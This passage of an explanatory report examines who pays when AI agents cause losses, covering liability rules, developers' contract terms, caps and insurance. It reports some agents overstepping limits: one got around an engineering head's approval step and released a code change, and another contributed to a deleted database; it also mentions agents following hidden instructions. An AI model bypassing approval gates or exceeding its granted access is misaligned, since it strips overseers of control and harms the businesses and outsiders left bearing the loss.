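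However, the rule also gives a foundation developer a reason not to let its engineers help the software firm design safeguards, because their help could expose the developer to a claim that it took part in the integration. Technical advice about a component doesn't normally count as taking part, but a cautious legal department may prefer to provide only written documentation.

### Paying first and dividing the loss later

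The Singapore group's version of joint liability would greatly help a victim who can't tell which firm was at fault, or whose obvious defendant has no money.

Suppose an agent causes a $500,000 loss for which the software firm is 60% responsible and the foundation developer is 40% responsible, but the firm has only $50,000 in assets. If each paid only its own share, the victim would get $250,000, with $50,000 from the firm and $200,000 from the developer. Under joint liability, the victim gets all $500,000. The developer can recover only $50,000 from the firm, so it pays $450,000 of a loss for which it was 40% responsible.

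This gives the developer a strong reason to find out who is building on its model and to insist on safeguards or insurance. The developer may also refuse small customers. The group expected contribution proceedings to take a long time, and suggested naming one party in advance to compensate the victim first. But choosing that party is difficult, because the firm closest to the victim may be the poorest, and the richest firm may have had the least to do with the harm.

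### Dividing the loss by its source

A more intuitive approach is to hold whoever caused the failure liable. The user would be liable for reckless instructions, the foundation developer for faults in the model, and the integrator for faults in the product's design. Some members of the Singapore group favoured a similar split, with model developers responsible for general risks such as data leaks and hidden instructions, and deployers for the risks of their particular use. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model and should do more at the start. Lior similarly told Axios that leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while firms that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

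PocketOS's deleted database shows the limits of tracing harm to its source, because all four companies in the chain contributed to the loss. Tracing works better when the fault is confined to one part of the chain, as when a connector charges the wrong card.

### Agents from different developers

When two firms' agents deal with each other, courts also have to decide whose mistake led to a bad bargain. Singapore's courts considered this question for simpler software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update its security credentials, which cut its system off from outside market prices. A trading firm's algorithm then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to reverse the trades, arguing that the trading firm knew they were a mistake.

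An algorithm has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the majority considered what its programmer knew when writing it. The programmer did not know about the mistake, so the majority upheld the trades. The minority asked whether any reasonable trader who saw the result would have recognised an error.

The majority's test suits fixed rules, which a programmer can read in advance. It suits language models much less well, because nobody wrote down the agent's choices. If the outcome depends on what the programmer knew, a firm may also be better off not knowing what its agent is likely to do. The minority's test avoids this problem, but firms can't be sure which bargains a court will later find unreasonable. Neither test would easily settle the ambiguous coffee order, where both firms were honest and neither reading looks absurd.

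The proposals would put pressure on different parties, and each leaves something out.

| Rule | Party it would move to act | Failure it would leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Whoever omitted a safeguard that a victim can identify | Harm that happens although everyone took reasonable care |
| Negligence with a malfunction rule | Foundation developer | Slow drift and faults that look like normal decisions |
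| Strict liability for developers | Foundation developer | Excessive permissions, which the deployer has little reason to reduce |
| Component-supplier rule | Foundation developer and tool provider, each for its own part | Sound parts that fail together, if the integrator can't pay |
| Joint liability with later shares | The firm with the most money, which will press its partners | Harm that nobody can trace to a particular agent |
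| Division by source | The party in whose part the fault arose | Failures with several causes, such as PocketOS's |
| Majority rule in *Quoine* | The deployer whose agent can bind it to a bad trade | Obvious errors that the other side's programmer didn't anticipate |

### When everyone took care

The Singapore group's hardest problem was a loss that occurs even though every party did what it reasonably could. One member described a real agent that had fixed a bug in a company's code. The head of engineering was supposed to approve the change, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent got around the approval step in a way nobody had planned for and released the fix.

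In such cases, the victim bears the loss under a negligence rule. This is acceptable when the victim is the company that chose to use the agent, since it got the benefit and could have given the agent less access. It is much harder to justify for the people whose documents leaked from Z's servers, who gained nothing from Alice's agent and could control only where they kept their documents.

The group suggested considering how clearly firms had disclosed the agent's limits, how the benefits were distributed along the supply chain, and whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent. The distribution of benefits supports holding Y and the foundation developer liable, because they sell the product and can include the cost of harm in its price. A price that includes that cost would also discourage uses that aren't worth the risk, even if no extra care could make them safer. Disclosure is a weaker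 guide when the victim is a stranger, because a warning to Alice doesn't protect people who never saw it.

Unforeseeable acts should also become rarer as firms learn from incidents. The first time an agent got around an absent approver, it may have been a surprise. A firm that sells a similar agent a year later knows about the incident, or should, and can prevent a repeat. A court that asks what a reasonable firm knew at the time will therefore expect more of each new product, provided that firms disclosed the earlier failures.

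## How do contracts and insurance divide the risk in practice?

The retailer and the software firm can agree in advance who pays when the refund agent fails, and so can the software firm and the foundation developer. They do this mainly through warranties, indemnities and liability caps. A warranty is a promise about what the product will do. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified claims, such as a copyright lawsuit. A liability cap limits how much one party can owe the other.

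### What three developers' terms provide

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add product-specific rules to a general services agreement. The details of that agreement given here come from its May 2025 edition. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that a newer edition took effect on 1 January 2026. Its summary of the newer edition, which a model wrote and no person checked, gives the same cap.

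Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect in June 2025. Google Cloud has a general agreement and a long list of service terms, which it renumbered in February 2026.

All three companies also sell finished agents, so their terms cover agent sellers as well as model developers. OpenAI sells Dots, personal agents that can make purchases; Anthropic sells Claude Code, a coding agent; and Google sells Gemini Enterprise, which businesses use to build and run agents.

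| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an agent's actions | The customer, who must also supervise it | The customer, for all activity under its account | The customer alone |
| Warranty of performance | The service will broadly match its documentation | None | None |
| Claims the developer covers | Infringement of intellectual property | The same | The same |
| Claims the customer covers | Its applications, its content and misuse | Its inputs and misuse | Its applications, its data and misuse |
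| Cap | Twelve months' payments | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities | Fraud, infringement of the other side's intellectual property, death or injury through negligence |
| Most it owes over a preview feature | Nothing | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| Notice to customers | Of updates that materially reduce what the service can do | 30 days before new terms apply | 12 months before it ends a service |

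Google has the bluntest clause on agents, making the customer "solely responsible" for what an agent does, for deciding whether it suits the job, for the access it gets and for supervising it in live use. OpenAI's clause, added on 30 September 2026 according to ConductAtlas, requires customers to set limits, review the agent's actions, watch their accounts and report payment errors to the bank promptly. A customer can reasonably watch its own bank account, but reviewing the agent's actions is harder, as the testers in Anthropic's coding study showed.

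OpenAI's warranty gives the software firm some protection if the documentation is specific. For example, if the documentation stated that a certain setting always returns amounts as plain numbers, and an update then added pound signs, the firm would have a claim. But documentation seldom includes a guarantee of how often a model will be right.

All three developers also disclaim responsibility for other companies' tools. If the payment connector charges the wrong card, the software firm has to seek any remedy under the payment company's contract.

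### Copyright cover and harmful actions

A developer's promise to indemnify a customer may cover less than the customer expects. If the refund agent writes a product description that copies a rival's catalogue, and the rival sues the retailer, the developer's copyright indemnity may help, provided the retailer is the developer's customer. The indemnity doesn't apply if the agent deletes a trader's records or pays out her balance, because her claim isn't about intellectual property.

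Google Cloud lists Gemini Enterprise among the services whose output it indemnifies, but under its service terms an agent's actions are not output. The indemnity may therefore cover the text an agent writes, but it does not cover anything the agent does with that text.

Even the copyright cover may be limited for agents. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service with technology from elsewhere, and OpenAI excludes output that a customer combines with other companies' products. An agent is such a combination because it joins a model to the integrator's program and several suppliers' tools. How far the exclusions apply would depend on whether the combination caused the infringement.

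OpenAI also withdraws the copyright indemnity if the customer switched off or ignored a relevant safety feature. This condition is sensible because it gives customers a reason to keep safeguards on. A developer could cover harmful agent actions on similar terms, for example if the customer had used the developer's prompt-injection classifiers and given the agent an access token with narrow permissions. None of the three offers this in its standard terms.

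Customers make broader promises to developers. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the software firm must cover third-party claims related to its application, whatever the claim is about. If a trader sued OpenAI over a refund, OpenAI could ask the software firm to pay. Anthropic's version covers claims related to the customer's inputs, which could also include many claims, because every refund begins with an input.

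### A $2 million loss

Suppose the retailer pays the software firm $60,000 a year, and their contract caps liability at twelve months' fees. Over one weekend the agent pays out $2 million in wrong refunds from the retailer's account, and nobody can get the money back. The software firm had promised to compare each refund with the order price but hadn't.

The retailer proves the breach and recovers $60,000, or 3% of its loss.

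The software firm tries to recover that $60,000 from the foundation developer, but it will probably get nothing. Its contract with the developer has a higher liability cap, because it pays $300,000 a year to serve all its customers. But it has lost only $60,000, and it still has to show that the developer did something wrong. Under Anthropic's terms it bought the model "as is", and under OpenAI's it would have to show that the service didn't match the documentation.

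| Party | Loss if the developer owes nothing | Loss if the integrator recovers in full |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer (deployer) | $1,940,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Software firm (integrator) | $60,000 | $0 |
| Foundation developer | $0 | $60,000 |

The cap between the retailer and the software firm therefore also protects the developer. Even if the model caused the whole failure, the developer would owe no more than $60,000 through this chain of contracts. The retailer might try to sue the developer directly for negligence, but it would have the usual difficulty proving fault and recovering a purely financial loss.

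The cap also changes which safeguards the software firm will pay for. Suppose a better check would remove a 1% yearly chance of this loss. It would save $20,000 a year on average, but only $600 of that would go to the software firm. The firm would install the check if it cost $100 but not if it cost $5,000, even though it would save the retailer $19,400 a year on average.

### Why the caps don't bind an outsider

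Now suppose the $2 million came out of the balances of traders who sell through the retailer's site. They never signed the software firm's contract or the developer's, so neither cap applies to them. If the law gives them a claim against the software firm, they can claim the full $2 million.

They might sue the developer instead. If they won, a developer with OpenAI's terms could demand the whole sum from the software firm, because the claim concerns the firm's application and the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. A contract could therefore move to the integrator a loss that a court or legislature had placed on the developer. If the software firm had only $50,000, the developer would recover that and bear the other $1.95 million.

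Courts may not always uphold liability disclaimers. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, expects them to scrutinize disclaimers by a party that in practice designed or controlled the agent. It also stresses that contracts between businesses and vendors don't bind consumers or regulators.

A customer can't sign away an outsider's right to refuse an agent access. Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a US federal court ordered a temporary halt to this, finding that Amazon could probably show that it hadn't authorised the access, even though its customers had. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reported that the case had gone to an appeals court, and warned that such rulings could let large platforms decide which agents their customers may use.

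Some websites protect themselves more simply, by covering agents in their own terms. ConductAtlas quotes a clause from the grocery service Instacart that extends to access by AI agents that a customer enables. The website then has a contract with the customer that applies to the agent's access, and the customer may have to pay for harm the agent does there.

### How typical are these terms?

TermScout, a firm that rates contracts, reported with Stanford's CodeX centre in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17% of contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation. OpenAI's terms are therefore more generous than most on indemnity and warranty.

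Liability caps are also common outside AI. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* counts them on 285 of 352 platforms (81%), including many that don't sell AI, and suppliers of ordinary software capped their liability long before agents existed. Agents have increased the possible loss relative to the fee. Unlike a $60,000 program that only displays refund requests, an agent that issues refunds could pay out $2 million by itself.

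Both figures are based on the terms suppliers publish. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts and keep them private, so outsiders can't tell how often a bank or a supermarket gets a higher cap.

### Clauses written for agents

Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that deployers ask vendors for an indemnity that covers unauthorised conduct by an agent and system malfunctions, as well as copyright and privacy. It expects vendors to make the indemnity conditional on human oversight. This condition is a risk for the retailer, because if its staff have to review every refund but approve 97% of them at a glance, the vendor may have a good argument for refusing to pay.

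Narrower clauses may do more for safety. A contract can set a permission limit, such as a promise that the product will never pay more than £200, or pay any card except the original one, without approval. If the agent then pays £300 without approval, the retailer can show that the software firm broke its promise and needn't prove carelessness. This gives the firm a reason to put the limit in code.

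The retailer also needs logs to prove what happened. A clause can require the software firm to log every tool call and the model version that made it, keep the logs for a fixed period, and hand them over within days of a loss. Without such a clause, the party the retailer wants to sue may be the one with the best evidence.

Notice of model changes is harder to get. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires notice only when an update materially reduces what the service can do, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that makes the model write "£35.00" instead of "35.00" doesn't reduce what the service can do, so it wouldn't require notice. The software firm can promise the retailer notice of its own changes, such as a move to a new model version, but not of changes the developer hasn't told it about.

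Audit rights have a similar problem. OpenAI will send a customer its latest independent audit once a year on request, but the audit covers security policies and controls. The retailer would learn more if it had the right to test the product with made-up claims whenever the model changes.

The parties can estimate what a higher cap would cost. With a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million loss, raising the cap from $60,000 to $1 million adds $9,400 a year to the software firm's expected cost, about 16% of the fee. The firm might charge more than that, because it also has to stay solvent in a year when the loss occurs. A separate, higher cap for only the most dangerous failures, such as payments above the agreed limit, would cost less.

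Developers can already suspend their customers. Anthropic can do so if it reasonably believes that its service is under attack or that the customer is breaking its rules, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. Google can suspend a customer that doesn't fix a breach of its usage policy within 24 hours, according to ConductAtlas. These powers help contain misuse, but the retailer needs its own right to stop the agent immediately, and a way to pay refunds if the developer stops it first.

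### Asking for proof

A promise is more useful if the customer can check it. CoSAI's framework leaves penalties to contracts, but its appendix on evidence lists what a customer can ask for, with greater demands for agents that have more freedom.

| How the agent works | Evidence that CoSAI calls for |
|---|---|
| A person starts each action | A list of which tools it may use, and ordinary logs |
| A person approves or supervises its actions | Proof that approvals or guardrails work, records of attempts to cross boundaries, quarterly tests that a person can override it |
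| It acts mostly or wholly by itself | Regular reviews of its permissions, full logs including messages between agents, tests of the off switch every month or after each deployment |

For fully autonomous agents, CoSAI's list also includes attacks by a test team at least once a quarter. The permission reviews and the tests of the off switch are the best items on the list, because they check controls that were missing or worked badly in several of the incidents described earlier, and because a customer can understand the results without knowing how the model works.

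CoSAI wants the records to capture the agent's chains of reasoning, but a software firm that uses a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic would find these difficult to supply because it gets summaries at most.

CoSAI also lists the minimum that each type of vendor should provide. Model providers should give customers the results of attack tests, among other documents. Agent providers should describe how the agent behaves and how to override it, and supply a standard auditor's report on security. A vendor could provide all three without revealing how often its agent pays the wrong amount, so the retailer should also ask for that figure, measured on the retailer's own past claims.

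### What insurance pays for

Insurance can cover some of the losses a contract leaves with the retailer, but the type of policy matters. The software firm's professional liability policy pays only what the firm legally owes. If the contract caps that at $60,000, the insurer pays the retailer no more than $60,000, even if the policy has a limit of $5 million. To cover the rest, the retailer needs to buy a policy that insures its own losses. No cap reduces what the software firm owes the traders, so the firm's policy could pay their claim in full.

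A contract can also promise more than the firm's insurance will cover. Many liability policies exclude sums that a firm owes only because it promised to pay them. A software firm that agrees to a broad indemnity for its agent's actions may therefore be promising money that neither it nor its insurer will pay. This is why Frankfurt Kurnit's list of subjects for vendor contracts includes insurance requirements as well as audit rights.

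Older business policies often don't mention AI, which leaves the insurer and the policyholder to argue about cover after a loss. Some insurers have started to exclude it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation that arise from generative AI. General liability policies wouldn't normally cover wrong refunds anyway. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies on professional mistakes and directors' liability. This type of exclusion would leave a software firm without cover for the most likely claims about its agent.

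A loss caused by an agent could also be covered by neither a contract nor an insurance policy. Google's terms don't treat an agent's actions as generated output, so Google's indemnity doesn't cover them. An insurer could still apply its exclusion for generative AI output by arguing that a tool call is text written by a generative model.

Other insurers are willing to cover AI failures. In 2025 Armilla began to sell cover through Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI product performs worse than expected. It first assesses the product to set a baseline for expected performance. This suits a fault introduced by an update, because performance then falls below the baseline. It suits the lost-parcel fault less well, since an agent that has believed false stories from its first day hasn't got worse.

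The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched the same year, combines insurance with a standard for agents called AIUC-1. The standard requires an outside audit, and technical tests at least once a quarter. Regular testing suits agents better than a single inspection because models and attacks change within months. But tests of a vendor's product can't show what access each customer will give it, so an insurer that covers the retailer would also have to look at the retailer's tokens and approval gates.

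### Do insurers know enough to set a price?

An insurer starts with the chance of a loss and its likely size. For the $2 million weekend, a 1% yearly chance means an average cost of $20,000 a year, and a 0.1% chance means $2,000. The insurer has to know which estimate is closer to the true chance before it can offer a sensible premium.

An insurer can answer that question only slowly from experience. If 300 similar agents run for a year without a loss, the insurer can be about 95% confident that each agent's yearly chance of a loss is below 1%, because at 1% there would be only a 5% chance of no losses (0.99^300). Showing that the chance is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 agent-years without a loss, or ten years with 300 agents. By then most of the agents would be running on new models. Even the same model can look far weaker against a better attacker, as Anthropic's results on hidden instructions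 showed.

Shared faults cause a deeper problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, costing $1 million in total, and it will very rarely see more than 20. If instead all the shops use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of one bad update that hits every shop, the average cost is still $1 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in a bad one, so it needs much larger reserves and will charge for holding them.

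Insurers can manage this by capping the total they will pay for any one model's failure, or by spreading their customers across several models. Almost all leading agents run on models from three companies, which limits how much spreading customers can help.

Insurers set low limits, write broad exclusions and demand tests because of this uncertainty, but their cover can still be useful. They have long insured new risks before they had good data, usually at a high price and for small amounts. An insurer also sees claims from many firms, so it can learn which controls work. It could then charge less to firms that delay deletions by 48 hours or give an agent a token that allows only refunds. But an insured retailer has less reason to check its refunds, so the insurer should make it pay the first part of any loss.

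### Good management or bargaining power?

Suppliers can defend their terms by arguing that contracts give each risk to the party best placed to manage it, and some evidence supports this. Developers keep the risk that their training data infringed copyright, and only they know what they trained on. Customers take responsibility for an agent's access, which they control. A cap on the developer's liability can also make sense, because the retailer knows how much an agent failure could cost it and the developer doesn't. If developers carried that risk for every customer, a small shop would pay a price that reflected a bank's losses.

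The blanket clauses on agents' actions do not closely follow each party's ability to manage risk. Under Google's terms, the customer is responsible for a wrong payment whether it came from the customer's careless permissions or from a fault in Google's model that no customer could find. Terms based on the ability to manage risk would treat these two cases differently. They would also set liability caps by type of failure, whereas all three developers base theirs on a year's fees.

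Bargaining power explains these features better. Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice, and a small customer can realistically only accept them or leave. Anthropic limits its liability for preview features to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is less. For merchants that supply product listings, OpenAI caps its own total liability at $1,000 but requires the merchant to indemnify it. It seems unlikely that $1,000 is the right share of so many different risks.

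Many customers may prefer a lower price to a higher liability cap, but they can only choose well if they know how often the product fails, and vendors rarely publish that. The best way to test whether bargaining power affects the caps would be to compare the private contracts of large and small customers that use the same agent for the same work. If the large customers got much higher caps for the same price per refund, bargaining power would be the likely reason, since the supplier would be equally able to prevent the failure in both cases.
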